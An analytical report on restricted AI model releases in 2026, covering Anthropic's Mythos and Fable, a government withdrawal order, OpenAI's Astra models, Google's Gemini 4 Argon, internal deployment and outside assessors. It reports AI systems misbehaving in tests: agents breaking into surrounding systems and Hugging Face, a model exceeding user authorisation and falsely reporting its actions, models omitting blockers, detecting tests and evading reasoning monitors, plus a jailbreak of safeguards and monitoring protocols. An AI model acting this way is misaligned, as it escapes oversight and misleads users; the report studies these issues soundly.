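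Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The AI vendor WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, which is the usual next step after a preview. Anthropic hoped to release other models of that class once it could do so safely.

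Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in an update that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could check, disclose and patch the flaws, so the value of the partners' head start depended on how quickly they made repairs. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

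A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on one new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public got a model comparable to Mythos Preview about two months after the preview, but the filters limited use of the cybersecurity skills that had led to the preview's restriction.

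Anthropic has kept this division. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. But the restricted line is now easier to access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply through verification programmes, and the price per unit of text is about two-thirds lower than for Mythos Preview.

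Restricting who can use a model does not guarantee how they will use it. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a defensive project, but the *Financial Times* reported that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

Three days after the June launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

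Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models.

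OpenAI's staff had similarly defended ChatGPT as no worse than what was already available. The argument works better here, because the concern was whether one technique would give an attacker a new ability, and apparently it didn't. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, and the government's letter contained no evidence to compare with it.

Before the launch, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The order followed a narrower finding that the government received after release, so extensive outside testing did not settle whether the model could stay available.

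Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Commerce approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce had accepted Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases, but kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

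Anthropic objected to the lack of a transparent legal process based on technical facts, not to the government having the power to block releases. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much new ability it gives, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. A scale like this would give the two sides something specific to disagree about, but it would not decide who can withdraw a product.

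### GPT-5.6 and the government's customer list

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to a small group of partners. OpenAI had agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the US government had to clear each customer first. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review before release.

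The request followed concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. TechSpot cites a report that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

OpenAI's tests provided some support for caution. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three models, about matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's restriction had therefore given defenders less than three months before another company had a similar model. But OpenAI did not rate Sol as Critical under its Preparedness Framework. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

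The government thus asked for a tighter release than OpenAI's own rules required. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept good tools from developers and from people defending their systems. It agreed to the restricted preview because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks. It also used the preview to find out how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. This was worth testing, although a few large partners may not do the same kinds of work as everyone else.

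### Gemini 4 Argon

Google voluntarily limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, when it announced the model on 30 September. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. According to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, trusted cyber defenders got access first, with paying programmers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan next, but there was no date for a general launch. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google planned to widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough.

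That took 13 days. On 13 October, Google announced that the model was available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), but its app and search engine offered it to subscribers on two paid plans (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). Thirteen days could be long enough for testers to find some jailbreaks and for Google to fix its filters, but it is very little time for defenders to repair their software, given how slowly Anthropic's partners had been able to patch what they found.

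Google has stricter rules for versions of its models that it adapts for cybersecurity. In July it offered one, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* now sets the conditions for such models. Google runs background checks on each organisation, which may give access only to its own security staff and must track what they do.

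On 23 November Google declared one of these versions, Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, "generally available", but only for work it had approved through Fairwind, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google usually uses that label for products all customers can buy, but most customers can't buy this one. ChatGPT was labelled a preview even though anyone could use it, so neither "preview" nor "generally available" reliably shows how many people can use a product.

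| Model | Access limited | Who decided | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5, with cybersecurity filters, on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | US Commerce Department | 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June; switched off on 12 June | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Some American organisations from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Planned for within weeks; the stronger GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
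| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Google | 13 October, for paying subscribers |

### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

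OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built a complete attack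 that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. Sol had not managed a complete browser attack in OpenAI's tests in June.

Before releasing a Critical model such as Astra, OpenAI had to guard against people using it for attacks and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's main published results compare Astra with Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
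|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task | 56% | Never |

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a big improvement, but roughly one request in twelve still got past the model's training, and attackers can keep trying. OpenAI relied on further safeguards, including filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, to catch requests the model did not refuse.

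OpenAI based the second test on the July break-in at Hugging Face. It gave a model very hard tasks and left the surrounding systems open to attack, to see whether the model would cheat. The result is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how many times OpenAI ran the test. Zero attempts to cheat in 100 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and the next failure might be different.

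Twenty-five days after its first warning, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and then to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, so Astra had a mass launch and a restricted preview at the same time. OpenAI also warned ordinary users that the safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

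OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and did not restart its largest run until 28 August, a delay that was probably expensive. But the company also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Later that September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the cancellation. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

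The problem was alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Together these faults are worse than either alone, because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the agent exceeded its instructions.

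OpenAI compared a new model with one already on the market, as it had with ChatGPT, but this time the comparison led it to stop a release. It also kept the promise it made in 2025, after the flattering GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

Academics who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

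His warning is relevant to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI could reduce these omissions substantially by adding instructions to Codex.

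Failing to mention a missing file is much less serious than concealing a break-in, so OpenAI may have been right to treat the two models differently. But both models had become worse at telling users what had happened. Outsiders would need to see the pass marks to know why one model failed and the other passed.

The tests may also be losing value. According to system card passages quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading software that monitors its reasoning. A good score is weaker evidence when a model can tell a test from real work.

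### Keeping a model inside the company

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these were hard to contain or control. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

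OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic had already paused general releases of new advanced models that month. It said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's point is correct, although internal use removes some risks. Criminals can't ask the model for help unless they steal it or recruit an employee. A flaw in how it responds won't affect hundreds of thousands of people in a mental health crisis. The company also controls every copy and can shut them all down.

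Even before release, a model may do something nobody asked for. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged this risk greater inside the company than among customers. OpenAI acknowledged in its September account of Astra that the risk applies to internal development as well as public use.

Models inside a lab may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that labs had run models with cybersecurity safeguards off and without enough red-teaming. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses for public versions. Companies have reason to test this way, since they need to know what a model can do without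 safeguards, but the most dangerous version of a model may therefore be one that customers never use.

OpenAI described stricter monitoring in August. Small detectors check the model's activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, or they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

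OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September. If that run was subject to the 30-minute rule, OpenAI broke the rule within five weeks of publishing it.

Internal use also creates problems that a release would reduce. Independent researchers can't examine the model, and ordinary users can't find and report its faults, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Only the company benefits from the model's abilities, including by using them to build the next model. Chan and co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder warn in a paper that AI could soon speed up its own development. If it does, a lab that releases nothing could still move further ahead of everyone who might check its work.

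Strictly monitored internal use may still be the best short-term option for a model that fails its tests, but it is a poor permanent solution unless someone outside the company can see what is happening.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

That autumn, both companies began letting outsiders in. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the six to bank examiners, officials who work inside the large banks they check.

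METR decides what to publish about Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Other evaluators get less access to Anthropic and have more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

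METR's position at Anthropic seems slightly stronger on paper, because broad access makes it easier to follow unexpected leads. An assessor with an agreed scope may notice a problem just outside it and have no right to investigate. But four organisations with different methods may find things that one would miss, and OpenAI would find it harder to pressure all four.

Redactions are sometimes necessary, since a report on a dangerous model could contain instructions for an attack. A delay can be reasonable for the same reason, if the company needs time to fix a flaw. But a report that appears a month after a launch cannot influence the decision to launch. The 22-day delays for the safety reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research kept those reports from influencing the launch decisions, even without any redactions. It would help if assessors could at least publish the date they submitted a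 report and how much the company removed.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR works inside Anthropic with Anthropic's agreement, and the announced rights cover access and publication. Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what to release. The arrangements are valuable because they should make it harder for either company to mislead the public or its own board, but an assessor who thinks a launch is dangerous can mainly warn people about it.

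### Who should be able to stop a release?

Jasper Jackson thought that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that a private company should not be making such decisions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), he gave OpenAI credit for apparently acting without outside pressure but objected that the public had to depend on it doing so.

The mildest alternative is an ethics board, a group that a company sets up to examine its conduct. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest the board could write a company's release strategy, review individual launches or commission outside tests. Depending on its powers, it might also delay or veto a release. They think the board's value depends on its members' expertise and resources, and on whether its decisions are binding. They also warn that other teams might become less careful if they expect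 the board to catch their mistakes.

Review boards have a mixed record. DeepMind's review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, because of objections to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Google launched Bard against the advice of two of its reviewers, and a board that it could ignore would have been in much the same position.

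Rival labs have the expertise and computing power that most ethics boards lack. Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and also develops its own, provided an example of what rivals can find in its report on Fable 5. Yet a rival may benefit from a competitor's delay, and a lab might not want to show its unreleased models to competitors. Two rivals could also agree to review each other leniently. Rivals' findings would be most useful if an independent body had to repeat the tests before acting on them. The government imposed its order on Fable 5 within three days of the launch, before Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models.

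Government testers have less commercial interest. After the dispute in June, Anthropic promised American officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can run their own tests before a broad release. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a government may have other reasons to want a model early or to keep it from foreigners.

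Governments could also require independent audits by law. Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included mandatory audits of leading developers in a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Barez raised the main difficulty, which is how to use outside evaluators without letting the companies control the system for their own benefit. An auditor who depends on a lab for future work has a reason to be lenient. Licensing could help, because a regulator could set standards of competence and independence and revoke the licences of auditors who approved whatever they were shown. It could also leave too few qualified auditors, at least at first.

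Anthropic's own proposal would not require licences. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also criticised the plan to override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

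The role for courts fits Anthropic's June complaint. A judge would have made the government explain its concern about Fable 5 and let Anthropic respond with its tests of weaker models. The government would probably have lost on that evidence. A company that must withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening has a fair claim to a hearing. An emergency procedure could allow a short suspension before the hearing.

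But "imminent" and "catastrophic" together are a very hard standard to meet for a product that nobody has used yet. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra showed that the model was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its authority. That was a good reason to hold it back, but it would probably not have convinced a judge that a catastrophe was about to happen. Under Anthropic's draft, the government probably could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model.

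A law could deal with this by making the developer prove that a model is safe enough, instead of making the government prove that it isn't. Drug companies, unlike American carmakers, already need approval before they can sell a new product. Requiring approval for AI models would have delayed many harmless ones as well as the dangerous ones, and nobody yet has a test that reliably distinguishes them. A compromise would be to require approval only for models that reach a level such as OpenAI's Critical, and to have an outside evaluator rather than the developer decide whether a model has reached it.
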